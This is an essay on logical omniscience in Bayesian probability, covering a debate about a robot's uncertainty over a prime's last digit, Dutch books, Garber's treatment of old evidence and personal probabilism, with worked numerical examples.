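Together, the desiderata support Manfred's view of what a finished set of plausibilities must look like, but they don't specify what a robot should do if it has to answer before it has finished. In his discussion of thinking machines, Jaynes excludes operations that nobody can describe in detail and those that need infinitely many steps. Calculating the prime needs only finitely many steps, so by this test the machine can do it, though no real machine could finish.

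### Rain and wet grass

When Kurros asked which rule his robot broke, Manfred gave a small example. A robot has P(wet | rain) = 1 and sees that it is raining, so P(rain) = 1. It runs out of time before working out whether the grass is wet, and settles for P(wet) = 0.5. This breaks the rules, because

P(wet) ≥ P(wet and rain) = P(wet | rain) P(rain) = 1.

Kurros objected that this robot already has the result that it supposedly lacked the time to find. In his own version, the robot is certain that it is raining but has not yet proved I, the implication "rain implies wet", and gives it a probability of 0.5. The robot does know that rain and I together make the grass wet. Hence

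P(wet | rain) = P(wet | rain, I) P(I | rain) + P(wet | rain, not I) P(not I | rain)
= 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The second term is zero because I is false only if it rains and the grass stays dry. Once the robot has a proof of I, the probability of I rises to 1, and so does P(wet | rain). These numbers obey the product rule before and after the proof. Kurros had also set P(wet) to 0.5, then noticed that he had no choice, because "wet" and "rain implies wet" must have the same probability when rain is certain.

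In this calculation Kurros replaced P(I | rain) with P(I), on the grounds that the weather is irrelevant to whether rain implies wet grass. For the "implies" of truth tables, this is usually wrong. Suppose that the robot has not yet looked outside, and that P(rain) = 0.3 and P(wet | rain) = 0.5:

| Case | Probability | "Rain implies wet" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet grass | 0.15 | true |
| Rain, dry grass | 0.15 | false |
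| No rain | 0.70 | true |

The implication has probability 0.85, but only 0.5 given rain. Seeing rain lowers its probability by ruling out the cases in which it was true only because there was no rain. Kurros's starting value of 0.5 is impossible here, since the implication must have a probability of at least 0.7.

In general, let r = P(rain), with r above 0, and q = P(wet | rain). Then P(I | rain) = q and P(I) = 1 − r(1 − q), so

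P(I) − P(I | rain) = (1 − r)(1 − q).

The difference is zero only if r = 1 or q = 1, so the robot may treat the implication as independent of rain only if it is already certain of rain or certain that the grass is wet if it rains. Kurros took rain as given throughout, so his arithmetic is correct, but his reason for the step does not hold for a robot that has not seen the weather.

His reason fits a stronger proposition, L, that wet grass *follows from* rain. Rain doesn't affect whether L is true. But if L is false, the grass may be wet anyway, so the second term in his calculation can be above zero. If, say, P(L) = 0.2 and P(wet | rain, not L) = 0.375, then P(wet | rain) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Manfred had also confused the two ideas. He explained "A implies B" as meaning that "A and not B" is impossible, and another reader corrected him because the truth table makes it only false, not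 impossible. The philosopher Daniel Garber built a formal theory around propositions like L.

Even with this repair, the rain example does not settle the dispute about the prime, because the robot in that dispute has every premise it needs. Someone who knows only that it is raining is missing a premise, so they cannot deduce that the grass is wet, however good their logic. As Manfred complained, the axioms Kurros had picked did not determine the answer.

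A closer comparison is a robot that is certain of A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", but has never considered B by itself and gives C a probability of 0.5. If it now gives B a probability b, the modus ponens bound from the previous section requires b to be at least 1, because the robot is certain of A and "A implies B". The robot is also certain of "B implies C", so the same bound requires b to be at most P(C), which is 0.5, and no value of b meets both conditions.

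Manfred's claim that the product rule must fail somewhere is therefore correct only for a robot that has a number for every line of the proof. A robot that lacks some of these numbers may have no two that visibly conflict, but it cannot fill in the missing ones without breaking the rules. In the prime example, the robot lacks numbers for almost the whole calculation.

### Lewis Carroll's regress

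Another commenter accused Kurros of reintroducing a paradox from Lewis Carroll. In Carroll's 1895 dialogue, Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a conclusion from Euclid. The tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true then Z is true. The tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles now needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z is true, and so on without end.

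The usual lesson is that a rule of inference cannot be just another premise. Someone who accepts modus ponens goes directly from A and "A implies B" to B, without first adding a premise that permits the step. The commenter argued that Kurros had made the tortoise's mistake by giving "rain implies wet" its own probability, and that the laws of inference are axioms, so the robot will never establish with certainty that rain implies wet unless P(wet | rain) is 1 at the start.

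The accusation is unfair when applied to the rain example. "Rain implies wet" is an ordinary premise, which classical logic also needs. The rule of inference is the step from "rain" and "rain implies wet" to "wet", and Kurros gave that step full certainty when he set P(wet | rain, I) to 1. He would have followed the tortoise only if he had chosen a lower number. Van Horn's requirements rule out a lower number because "(A and (A implies B)) implies B" is a tautology.

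The commenter's claim that certainty must be there from the start is harder to answer. Let p be the statement that a particular list of formulas is a proof of D, the true statement about the digit. Checking such a list is a calculation, so if p is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic. A coherent robot that is certain of arithmetic therefore has P(p) = 1 before it sees the list, and seeing the list doesn't change any of its probabilities. Kurros wanted the robot to learn from a proof as it learns from other evidence, but it can do so only if it was uncertain of p, which is also a matter of logic. His account of learning therefore assumes that the robot may be uncertain about logic, which is what he was trying to justify.

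Carroll's story also helps Kurros. However many premises the tortoise accepts, it still has to apply a rule to reach the conclusion, and applying a rule takes time. Jaynes notes that whether B is deducible from A depends on a "toolbox" of other propositions that one accepts. A robot can accept all of those propositions and still have used few of them. When Kurros said that knowing some statements does not mean knowing their consequences, he was told that for an idealised system of logic it does. He replied that he was discussing a robot with finite resources, so by then the two sides were describing different reasoners.

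### Losing to a better calculator

Kurros later wrote that Manfred had more or less convinced him, but the problem was still unclear to him. He reasoned that if the robot's numbers were inconsistent, there should be a Dutch book against it. Manfred answered that someone who knows the digits of π can take money from someone who thinks they are evenly spread.

Kurros did not accept this as a Dutch book. He imagined three boxes, one of which contains a prize. A person who has looked inside can win money from someone who gives each box a probability of 1/3. But no set of bets at those odds would win in all three possible cases.

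He then constructed a better example, in which A entails B but the agent does not realise it. Suppose half the numbers on a list are multiples of 1,001, half are multiples of 13, and someone draws one at random. Let A be "it is a multiple of 1,001" and B "it is a multiple of 13". Since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, A entails B. An agent that has not factored 1,001 might treat A and B as independent, with P(A) = P(B) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.25. It will then sell two tickets for a total of 75 cents. It charges 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if A is false, and 25 cents for one that pays a dollar if A and B are both true.

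| Case | Agent's probability | Agent pays | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | $1 | loses 25 cents |
| A and not B | 0.25 | nothing | gains 75 cents |
| not A and B | 0.25 | $1 | loses 25 cents |
| not A and not B | 0.25 | $1 | loses 25 cents |

The agent thinks the deal is fair because it assigns a 1/4 chance to gaining 75 cents and a 3/4 chance to losing 25, and these balance. But exactly one ticket always pays, so the agent loses 25 cents whatever number comes up.

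Kurros then asked how this differs from losing to someone with more information. Suppose the numbers are replaced with cards, half of which have a red front and half a red back. The agent again assumes independence and sells the same two tickets. The buyer has looked through the pack and seen that every card with a red front also has a red back. The agent's probabilities, prices and loss are the same, yet people would normally call the agent with the cards uninformed and the agent with the numbers incoherent.

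The difference lies in which cases count as possible. A card with a red front and a blue back is compatible with everything the agent knows, so the bets on the cards do not lose in every possible case. If the possible cases are the rows of a truth table, the bets on the numbers do not lose in every case either, because the table includes a row for "A and not B". If only arithmetically possible cases count, that row is excluded and the two tickets form a Dutch book. The bets alone do not determine which set of cases is right.

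Requiring the bookmaker to know no more than the agent does not settle the matter. A bookmaker needs no information about a coin to profit from someone with odds of 55% on both sides, whereas the buyer of the tickets on the cards needs to have seen the pack. In the 1,001 example, the buyer needs no observation that the agent lacks, but does need a calculation that the agent has not done. Whether this counts as extra knowledge is the original question again. True Dutch books are also not always easy to detect, since odds on many long propositional formulas can be just as hard to check.

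An agent can protect itself against both kinds of opponent in the same way. Manfred suggested giving some probability to the hypothesis that the other person will pick the right digit. Suppose the agent gives 1% to the hypothesis that Manfred is always right about the digits of π, and otherwise expects him to be right one time in ten. Each time he names a digit, the agent sells him, at the price it considers fair, a ticket that pays a dollar if he is right. If he keeps being right, the price rises from 11 cents to 18, then 55, then 92, and the agent's total loss never exceeds about $2.25. The same calculation would limit its losses to someone who knew lottery results in advance, so this defence is no reason to treat logical ignorance as a different kind of failing.

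### Three claims about the robot

The argument between Manfred and Kurros involves three claims:

1. Any assignment that meets Cox's requirements must give D probability 1.
2. The robot's probabilities of 1/4 do not meet those requirements.
3. The robot is therefore irrational.

The first two depend on what the robot's propositions are and what its state of information X contains:

| Description of the digit | What X makes certain | Must D have probability 1? | Do probabilities of 1/4 comply? |
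|---|---|---|---|
| Four atomic propositions | Exactly one is true | No | Yes |
| Four sentences of arithmetic | The axioms of first-order logic and arithmetic | Yes | No |
| The output of a machine | It prints one of four digits | No | Yes |
| The output of a machine | Its complete program, and that it runs correctly | Yes | No |

The first description best fits Van Horn's (2017) theorem, which extends classical propositional logic and has a counting rule that assigns each digit a probability of 1/4. Manfred wrote that Cox's theorem applies to the robot if the robot can combine bets on mathematics with bets on dice, which can supply the intermediate plausibilities that R4 requires.

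A drawback of this solution is that X no longer contains everything the robot accepts. If the robot also accepts the axioms of arithmetic, leaving them out of X conflicts with a strict reading of Jaynes's IIIb. The robot can reduce the conflict by adding each completed deduction to X, as it did when it excluded the even digits and 5. X is then a record of those deductions, and a digit is possible if X does not exclude it. The philosopher Ian Hacking defended a similar idea of possibility.

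The machine descriptions come from the reader who questioned Manfred about Jaynes. In his view, mathematical symbols are only marks, so a question about a theorem is a question about what some physical mechanism will do. Before anyone sees the output, predicting it is an ordinary problem of inference. This helps only if the robot does not know how the mechanism works. If X includes the complete program, the output follows from X just as the digit follows from the axioms. The possibility of a fault makes little difference, because a robot that gives correct operation a probability of 0.999999 must give the correct output at least that probability.

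For any one description, claim 2 follows from claim 1, because 1/4 is not 1. Claim 3 does not follow from either, because Cox's theorem does not establish that a reasoner ought to meet the theorem's requirements however long that takes. Claim 3 also needs the premise that a reasoner is irrational whenever its numbers differ from those it would have after unlimited calculation. Manfred did not go that far. He concluded that the robot needed a different foundation for its bets, not that it should stop making them.

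Jaynes set a milder standard when he introduced his robot. He chose desiderata so that a rational person who found they were violating one would want to revise their thinking. The robot with the prime has in a sense already discovered a violation. It knows that the axioms determine the digit, so no coherent assignment that is certain of the axioms can give any digit a probability of 1/4. But it cannot tell which of the four possible revisions is correct.

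Revising at random would make the robot's probabilities less accurate. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Giving each of the four possible last digits a probability of 1/4 always results in a penalty of 9/16 + 3 × 1/16 = 0.75. Being certain of one digit results in a penalty of 0 if the digit is right and 2 if it is wrong. Primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally often in the long run, so a robot that guessed in this way for many large primes would be right about a quarter of the time. Its average penalty would be about 1.5, twice that of a robot that kept its incoherent probabilities of 1/4.

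Claim 3 is more plausible when the missing calculation is easy. An agent that loses 25 cents a round because it has never divided 1,001 by 13 could avoid the loss with a few seconds' work, and would be foolish not to if the stakes were high. How much blame it deserves depends on how hard the calculation is and how large the bet is, and Cox's requirements include neither.

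## Treating 'this follows from that' as one more uncertain proposition

A reasoner that has not found a proof can still have an opinion about whether one exists. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) treats "A entails B" as an atomic proposition with its own probability, which rises to 1 when the reasoner finds a proof. This makes precise what Kurros proposed informally for the robot. The paper's author, the philosopher Daniel Garber, wanted to answer an objection to Bayesian accounts of how evidence supports scientific theories, and was not thinking about huge primes.

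### The problem of old evidence

On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a theory T for someone if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). Clark Glymour objected in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that scientists often argue for new theories from facts they already know. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slightly over time, and astronomers had known for more than half a century that part of the shift was anomalous. On 18 November 1915 Einstein published a calculation from his new theory of gravitation that gave the correct figure of 43 seconds of arc per century, as Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, recounts. This looks like strong support for the theory. But E was already certain, so

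P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T),

and conditioning on E could not raise the probability of T at all.

One response is to ask how much E would have raised the probability of T if nobody had known E. Van Fraassen, in *The problem of old evidence* (1988), doubts that this question has a usable answer. Astronomers could have missed Mercury's anomaly only if their science had developed very differently, and nobody knows what such astronomers would have made of Einstein's theory. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), adds that without E people might never have formulated T. Garber thinks some version of this response can explain why we still call E good evidence today. It cannot explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915.

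Garber traces the difficulty to logical omniscience. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known what his equations entailed about Mercury as soon as he wrote them down, so his first probability for T would already have taken E into account. The real Einstein had to do the calculation, and according to Garber, learning from it that T entails E raised his confidence in T. Someone who designs a theory to yield a known fact makes no such discovery, and Garber accepts that the old evidence then adds nothing.

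So a theory of how people learn from observation also needs an account of how they learn logic. Garber also wanted such an account because he found it absurd to count ignorance of the smallest prime above one million as irrational, but not ignorance of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

Garber considered letting a reasoner who discovers that T entails E set P(E | T) to 1 and then restore coherence as best it can. But this rule does not determine whether P(T) should rise, fall or stay the same, and it has no effect in Mercury's case, because P(E | T) is already 1 when E is certain. He therefore chose to condition on the entailment itself.

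### The enlarged language

Garber starts with a propositional language L of ordinary atomic propositions and their compounds. For every A and B in L, he adds a new atomic proposition "A entails B". The language L* contains the old and new atoms and all their compounds. An entailment may rest on a long derivation in first-order logic, but L* represents it by a single atom. Only propositions of L can appear inside the new atoms, so L* cannot express "C entails that A entails B".

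Garber compares this approach to a hand-held calculator, in contrast to a scientific robot that takes in all information in one ideal language. A scientist enters only the hypotheses, evidence and entailments that matter to the problem, each as a letter. The scientist uses the letters' meanings to choose probabilities, but the calculator does not contain those meanings. The possible cases are therefore the rows of a truth table. Someone who bets against a real entailment does not lose in every row, so there is no Dutch book.

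With no further condition, the letter for "A entails B" could stand for anything. Garber adds one, a form of modus ponens:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

The truth table for A, B and "A entails B" has eight rows. The condition gives probability 0 to the row in which A and "A entails B" are true and B is false. A reasoner that is certain of "A entails B" must therefore have P(B | A) = 1 if P(A) is positive. If it learns that A entails each of two contradictory propositions, it must give A probability 0.

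The condition also means that "A entails B" can never be more probable than the truth-table implication "A implies B", though it can be much less probable. Once E is certain, "T implies E" is certain too, whatever T is. Garber warns against requiring "T entails E" to be certain whenever "T implies E" is, because someone already certain of the evidence about Mercury would then have no entailment left to discover.

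Garber proves that requiring modus ponens does not bring logical omniscience back. Some probability function meets the condition and gives every new atom "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. He constructs one by giving "A entails B" the same truth value as some proposition incompatible with A, which can usually be "not A". Then A and "A entails B" are never true together, so both sides of the condition are 0. The proof is correct, but it also shows how weak the condition is, since "not A" can satisfy it in place of "A entails B".

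### Learning that the theory entails the evidence

For a worked update, let T be Einstein's theory and E the known shift in Mercury's orbit, with P(E) = 1. Write K for "T entails E". Suppose that before the calculation P(T) = 0.3, P(K | T) = 0.6 and P(K | not T) = 0.2. E is true in every case that has positive probability:

| Case | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| T and K | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
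| T and not K | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
| not T and K | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 |
| not T and not K | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |

The probability of K is 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32. When the calculation establishes K, the product rule gives

P(T | K) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.5625.

The theory becomes almost twice as probable, although the probability of E has been 1 throughout. If the calculation had shown that E does not follow, the probability of T would have fallen to 0.12/0.68, or about 0.18.

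Garber notes that learning K raises the probability of T exactly when K is more probable if T is true than if T is false. A reasoner can think K more probable if T is true, even though whether some equations yield 43 seconds is a mathematical question that does not depend on whether they describe gravity correctly. If the theory is true and gives any figure for Mercury, that figure must be the observed one, whereas a false theory could give any figure.

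Garber proves a general result about such cases. Let s be the probability of T and r that of K, both strictly between 0 and 1. Apart from some degenerate choices of T and E, a reasoner that is certain of E can set

P(T and K) = rs + ε

for any small positive ε, and learning K will then raise the probability of T. In the example rs is 0.096 and ε is 0.084. If ε is zero, learning K has no effect on T, and if ε is negative, T becomes less probable. Old evidence can therefore confirm a new theory in Garber's system, but nothing in the system guarantees that it will.

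### Cox's requirements in the enlarged language

Garber relies on the betting argument for the probability rules but mentions Cox's 1961 book as another way to reach them. Van Horn's five requirements apply to L* unchanged, since they concern only atomic propositions, their compounds and truth tables. R2.1 does not make K certain, because no truth table connects the letter K with the calculation that establishes it. The three atoms that R4 requires can come from L.

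Garber's condition adds to the reasoner's state of information X, so that every proposition of the form "if A and 'A entails B', then B" is certain. The derivations of the product and sum rules do not depend on what X contains, so a reasoner can be uncertain about entailments without breaking any of Cox's requirements.

This also gives the robot a way to learn from a proof. Let A be a single letter of L that stands for the conjunction of the finitely many axioms needed to calculate the 3^^^3-th prime. The robot can be certain of A and give each of the four possible last digits a probability of 1/4. It can also give "A entails that the digit is 7" any probability up to 1/4. If it finds a proof from A that the digit is 7, it becomes certain of this entailment and, by Garber's condition, the probability of 7 rises to 1.

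However, the robot treats A as a single letter, so even though it is certain of A, it can't infer anything about addition or primes from it until someone checks a derivation outside L* and enters the result.

Cox's requirements also do not supply the connection between T and K that made the update work. Under Van Horn's 2017 rule, which counts truth assignments, a premise containing only E and Garber's condition leaves four rows of equal weight, because T and K can be true or false in any combination. T therefore has a probability of 1/2 both before and after the reasoner learns K. The calculation can favour Einstein's theory only if the premise includes information about how true and false theories differ in what they entail.

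### Which logical truths the reasoner may miss

Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology of L*, however long, even when checking it is infeasible. Eells argues that this demands too much and, in another respect, too little. It demands too little because the reasoner may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F", since a sentence with a quantifier is a single letter in L*. Replacing L* with a first-order language would solve neither problem, because that language would also contain logical truths too complex for anyone to recognise and would still exclude some simple ones.

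The treatment of similar cases also looks arbitrary. Suppose T and E are single letters in L* but, written out in full, have a complicated propositional structure that makes T entail E. L* may also contain two compounds, A and B, with exactly the same structure. The reasoner has to be certain that A implies B but may doubt that T entails E. Eells finds it hard to see why someone who grasped the first connection would miss the second.

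Even within L*, a reasoner who must be certain that "A implies B" is true may be uncertain whether A entails B. Garber replies that knowing a statement to be true differs from knowing it to be logically valid. He offers an optional rule that makes the entailment certain whenever the implication is a tautology of L*. Adopting this rule would weaken his account only slightly, because the entailments that interest scientists usually involve quantifiers.

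Eells would prefer a boundary based on how complex a logical fact is, but he does not construct one, and there is a serious obstacle to doing so. Respecting a few short equivalences commits a reasoner to every tautology. Entailments raise a similar problem, since Elga and Rayo (2021) point out in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that obvious ones chain together into ones that are far from obvious. A single assignment of probabilities therefore cannot respect all the easy entailments without respecting many hard ones.

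Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, question the whole strategy. People fail to be logically omniscient because they have limited resources for reasoning in their language. Restricting the language, as Garber does, represents the result of this limitation in some cases but not its cause. Likewise, L* can record that the robot has not found a proof, but it does not represent how much time the robot has or which steps it could take next.

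### Whether the new atoms mean "entails"

Garber acknowledges that his condition does not capture everything we expect of entailment. A reasoner can be certain of "A entails B" and "B entails C" and still give "A entails C" a probability of 0.5. It can also be uncertain that A entails B even when B follows from A by truth tables. Extra rules could exclude these cases, but Garber notes that each one brings the reasoner closer to logical omniscience.

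He also notes that "A and B" would satisfy the condition if it replaced "A entails B". Van Fraassen bases his main objection on this weakness. He imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that Einstein must have conditioned on *something* and labels this unknown proposition "T entails E", although the label would explain nothing. Garber's proposal is an advance only if the new letter means that T entails E, and van Fraassen argues that modus ponens is not enough to give it that meaning.

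The obvious addition is a version of conditional proof, the rule that if you can derive B by assuming A, you can conclude that A entails B. In van Fraassen's version, "A entails B" must have probability 1 if B is certain given A in every admissible alternative to the reasoner's present probabilities. The natural alternatives are those the reasoner could reach by learning more. But conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so once E is certain, it stays certain in all of them. The rule therefore brings back Glymour's problem, because it makes "T entails E" certain before anyone has done the calculation.

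Van Fraassen proves that the new atom, "A entails B", then always has the same probability as "A implies B". Garber's condition already ensures that the entailment is no more probable than the implication. If the reasoner learns "A implies B", the probability of "A and not B" falls to 0 and stays there whatever else the reasoner learns, so conditional proof makes "A entails B" certain. The entailment is therefore also at least as probable as the implication. Van Fraassen sees only one way to avoid this result, which is to admit alternatives in which the reasoner does not know E. That means asking again what people would have believed without the old evidence.

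However, his version of conditional proof is too strong for a bounded reasoner. Einstein's certainty about Mercury came from astronomers, and no one would treat their observations as a derivation from his field equations. Garber can reject the rule for this reason, but he then has to explain what "entails" means by reference to derivations, which L* does not represent. Garber's condition limits how the letter behaves without identifying what it means.

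Garber had suggested that the letter could also stand for other relations, such as "E is a positive instance of T". Van Fraassen points out that this relation need not satisfy modus ponens. Measurements of a gas can be an instance of a law connecting pressure, volume and temperature, but the law does not entail them. It entails only what the temperature must be *if* the pressure and volume have certain values. Likewise, relativity yields a figure for Mercury's orbit, and so entails E, only when combined with information about the Sun and Mercury.

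### When the discovery should count in a theory's favour

Garber showed that learning K can raise the probability of T, but not when it should. Richard Jeffrey gave a set of conditions under which it must, which Eells presents in simplified form. Let K′ be "T entails not E". Besides Garber's condition, they are:

- E is certain and T has positive probability.
- K and K′ each have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the reasoner is certain that they are not both true.
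- Learning that T entails either E or "not E", without learning which, would not make T less probable.

Since E is certain, T must be false if K′ is true, so P(T | K′) = 0. The probability of T given "K or K′" is therefore a weighted average of P(T | K) and 0, with both weights positive. P(T | K) is higher than this average unless P(T | K) is also 0, and by the third condition the average is at least P(T).

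Eells objects to the third condition. If P(T) is 0.6 and K and K′ are equally probable, the average is at most 0.5, so the condition fails. Yet the discovery may still support T. An investigator might suspect that Einstein's equations give a precise figure for Mercury but doubt that it will match the observed one, and so give K and K′ a probability of 0.1 each, with P(T | K) = 0.9. Learning only that the theory gives some definite answer would lower her probability for T from 0.6 to 0.45, but learning that the answer is correct would raise it to 0.9.

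No general rule is likely to cover every case. Jeffrey gives the example of a theory of acupuncture that turns out to entail the correct value of the gravitational red shift. This would count against the theory, because a theory of acupuncture that entails facts about gravity is probably inconsistent and so entails everything. Eells concludes that the effect of K depends on the theory's subject and the reasoner's background beliefs.

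John Earman raised a different objection in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Glymour had asked whether the astronomical data confirmed Einstein's theory, but Garber addressed whether learning of an entailment raised Einstein's confidence in it. Garber's answer is relevant to the history, but someone who hears of the theory and its success with Mercury at the same time never experiences that rise in confidence, and would still cite Mercury's orbit as evidence for relativity.

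Two reconstructions from 2015 drop the requirement that T entail E. Hartmann and Fitelson, in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, let X be the proposition that T adequately explains E, and Y the proposition that its best competitor does. They assume that T is more probable when it alone explains E than when neither theory does or when only the competitor does. They also assume that T is more probable when both explain E than when only the competitor does, and at least as probable as when neither does. These comparisons together imply that learning X raises the probability of T. For example:

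| Which theory explains E? | Probability of this case | Probability of T in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Only T | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only the competitor | 0.3 | 0.1 |

P(T) is 0.34 and P(T | X) is 0.55. The argument does not depend on Garber's condition or Jeffrey's, and it also applies to theories that make E probable without entailing it. But it assumes that T is at least as probable in each case where it explains E as in each case where it does not, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

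Jan Sprenger's reconstruction also has the reasoner learn X, the proposition that T explains E, but it uses probabilities in which E is still uncertain. A simplified version assumes that X makes E more probable if T is true, makes no difference to E if T is false, and does not by itself change the probability of T. Suppose T has probability 0.3, X has probability 0.5, and E has probability 0.9 if T and X are both true and 0.2 otherwise. Then P(T | E) is about 0.54, and P(T | E, X) is about 0.66. These assumptions explain why a successful explanation favours T, but they require a value for how probable E would be if nobody knew it, which is part of the difficulty Garber had tried to avoid.

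Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument and concludes that both later solutions are "either unsound or under-motivated". Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach, including Garber's version, and argues that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution.

*On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) proposes that a theory T gains support when people become more confident that it is the *only* way to account for the known evidence E. The inference then runs from E to T instead of from T to E. If we read the claim as the truth-table implication "E implies T", its probability equals that of T whenever E is certain, so becoming more confident of the implication is the same as becoming more confident of T. On that reading, we still need to explain how an investigator rules out the alternatives to T, which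 may take as much calculation as Einstein's work on Mercury did.

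## Requiring consistency only with the logic already worked out

Garber kept the probability rules unchanged and added entailments as new propositions. Several other accounts weaken the rules instead, so that probabilities have to agree only with the logic the reasoner has already worked out. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped create the theory of personal probability, explained why someone might want this in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In that theory, probabilities represent one person's degrees of belief, and the probability rules follow from requirements on how that person chooses between bets.

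One of Savage's difficulties concerns someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything their knowledge implies, so this person must compute the digit to comply, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage objected that this would be wasteful, and asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), calling the problem "entirely general" because it concerns logical consequence itself.

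A small example helps to compare the replies to Savage. An agent is certain of A, of "A implies B" and of "B implies C". It has inferred B from the first two and is certain of that too, but it has not yet inferred C. A coherent agent would have to give C probability 1. Can this agent give it 0.5?

### What a reasoner has not ruled out

Hacking changes what counts as possible by treating a proposition as *personally possible* for someone who does not know that it is false. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this into a general theory. There, a world (a complete description of how things might be) is personally possible for someone until they rule it out by observing, reasoning or some other mental activity.

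This weakens the Dutch book argument, under which a set of bets is irrational if it loses in every possible case. If the actual world were the only case that counted, every losing bet would be irrational, however well the bettor had judged the odds. Pettigrew also rejects counting only the worlds that really could have existed, since it would then be irrational not to know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man. He argues that being rational means doing as well as one can from one's own limited perspective, so the cases that matter are the personally possible worlds.

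Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's probabilities avoid a Dutch book over a given set of worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of those worlds, where each world is a list with 1 for each true proposition and 0 for each false one. If the worlds are the rows of a truth table, these averages are the ordinary probability functions. Using the personally possible worlds instead gives a weaker requirement, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. He also argues for it from accuracy, because for any probabilities that are not such an average, some alternative is closer to the truth in every one of these worlds.

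Suppose, for example, that someone gives R a probability of 0.3 and S a probability of 0.4, and that a third sentence Q is in fact the disjunction "R or S". The permitted probabilities for Q depend on how much of this the person has worked out:

| What the person has worked out | Personally possible truth values of R, S and Q | Permitted probability of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight combinations | 0 to 1 |
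| Q is "R or S" | TTT, TFT, FTT, FFF | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Also that R and S are not both true | TFT, FTT, FFF | 0.7 |

In the first row, the person can even think Q less probable than R. The ordinary rules apply again, one at a time, as the person learns which sentences are disjunctions or negations of others.

After the agent infers B, two kinds of personally possible world remain. A, B and the two implications are true in both kinds, but C is true in only one, so C can have any probability from 0 to 1. When the agent deduces C, it rules out the worlds in which C is false, and the probability of C becomes 1.

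However, worlds in which B and "B implies C" are true and C is false violate the truth table for "implies". The agent has already excluded the corresponding worlds for A and B, but that does not oblige it to exclude these. Hacking intended this, and he refused to require that what a person knows be closed even under modus ponens, because such conditions lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Eells objected that a person then counts as rational merely by being unaware of an incoherence, however obvious.

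Sinan Dogramaci raised a similar worry, that the requirement is empty because any proposition might be false given what some person or other knows. Pettigrew replies that it still binds particular people. He has proved many times that "p implies q" implies "not q implies not p", so he would violate the requirement if a mental slip left him only 50% confident of this. His reply shows that the requirement can be broken, but it does not answer Eells's objection, because the requirement still does not require anyone to take a logical step they have not yet taken.

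### How a deduction changes probabilities

The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities of this kind "evolving" in 1968, and later "dynamic", because they can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of who is winning can change during a long think, although the position and rules stay the same. On this view, the requirement to treat equivalent propositions as equally probable applies only to equivalences that the reasoner has already seen. The agent can therefore give C a probability of 0.5 now and 1 a moment later without contradicting itself.

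Seeing an equivalence may also affect the agent's other probabilities. Pettigrew distinguishes two ways to learn a logical fact. In one, the agent already has a probability for the fact, as Garber's scientist has for "T entails E", and conditions on it. In the other, the agent rules out worlds directly, and none of the propositions it had beforehand describes what it learned. The discovery that Q is "R or S" is the second kind, because the agent had probabilities only for R, S and Q.

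Those three probabilities may not be enough to determine the update. If each is 0.5, they fit an agent that gives all eight combinations of truth values equal weight. When that agent discovers what Q means, four combinations remain and Q is true in three of them, so its probability rises to 0.75. But the same three probabilities also fit an agent that gives half its weight to all three sentences being true and half to all three being false. Both cases are consistent with the discovery, so the probability of Q stays at 0.5. Pettigrew points out that some of the standard arguments for conditioning fail here, because they calculate expected values from probabilities that the agent does not have. Dutch book arguments still apply.

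He also argues that Garber's account depends on direct elimination. Someone who does not yet understand the letter for "T entails E" has to rule out the worlds in which T and that letter are true and E is false. One could add a compound proposition that is false in exactly those worlds and have the person learn that it is true. But the person would first have to learn what this proposition means, so the problem would repeat, much as the premises multiply in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

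Pettigrew uses a 1967 theorem by Good about the value of information to determine when ignorance of logic is irrational. Free information that a person can use before making a decision never lowers the decision's expected value, and raises it if some possible result would change what the person does. If the agent will win a dollar for saying correctly whether C is true, it should take the step if the effort of doing so is worth less than 50 cents to it, by the same reasoning that Kurros applied to the robot and the prime. Pettigrew still considers logical omniscience a requirement on ideal agents, because their computation is unlimited and free. Savage's bettor has to put effort into the calculation, and can rationally guess if the effort is too great.

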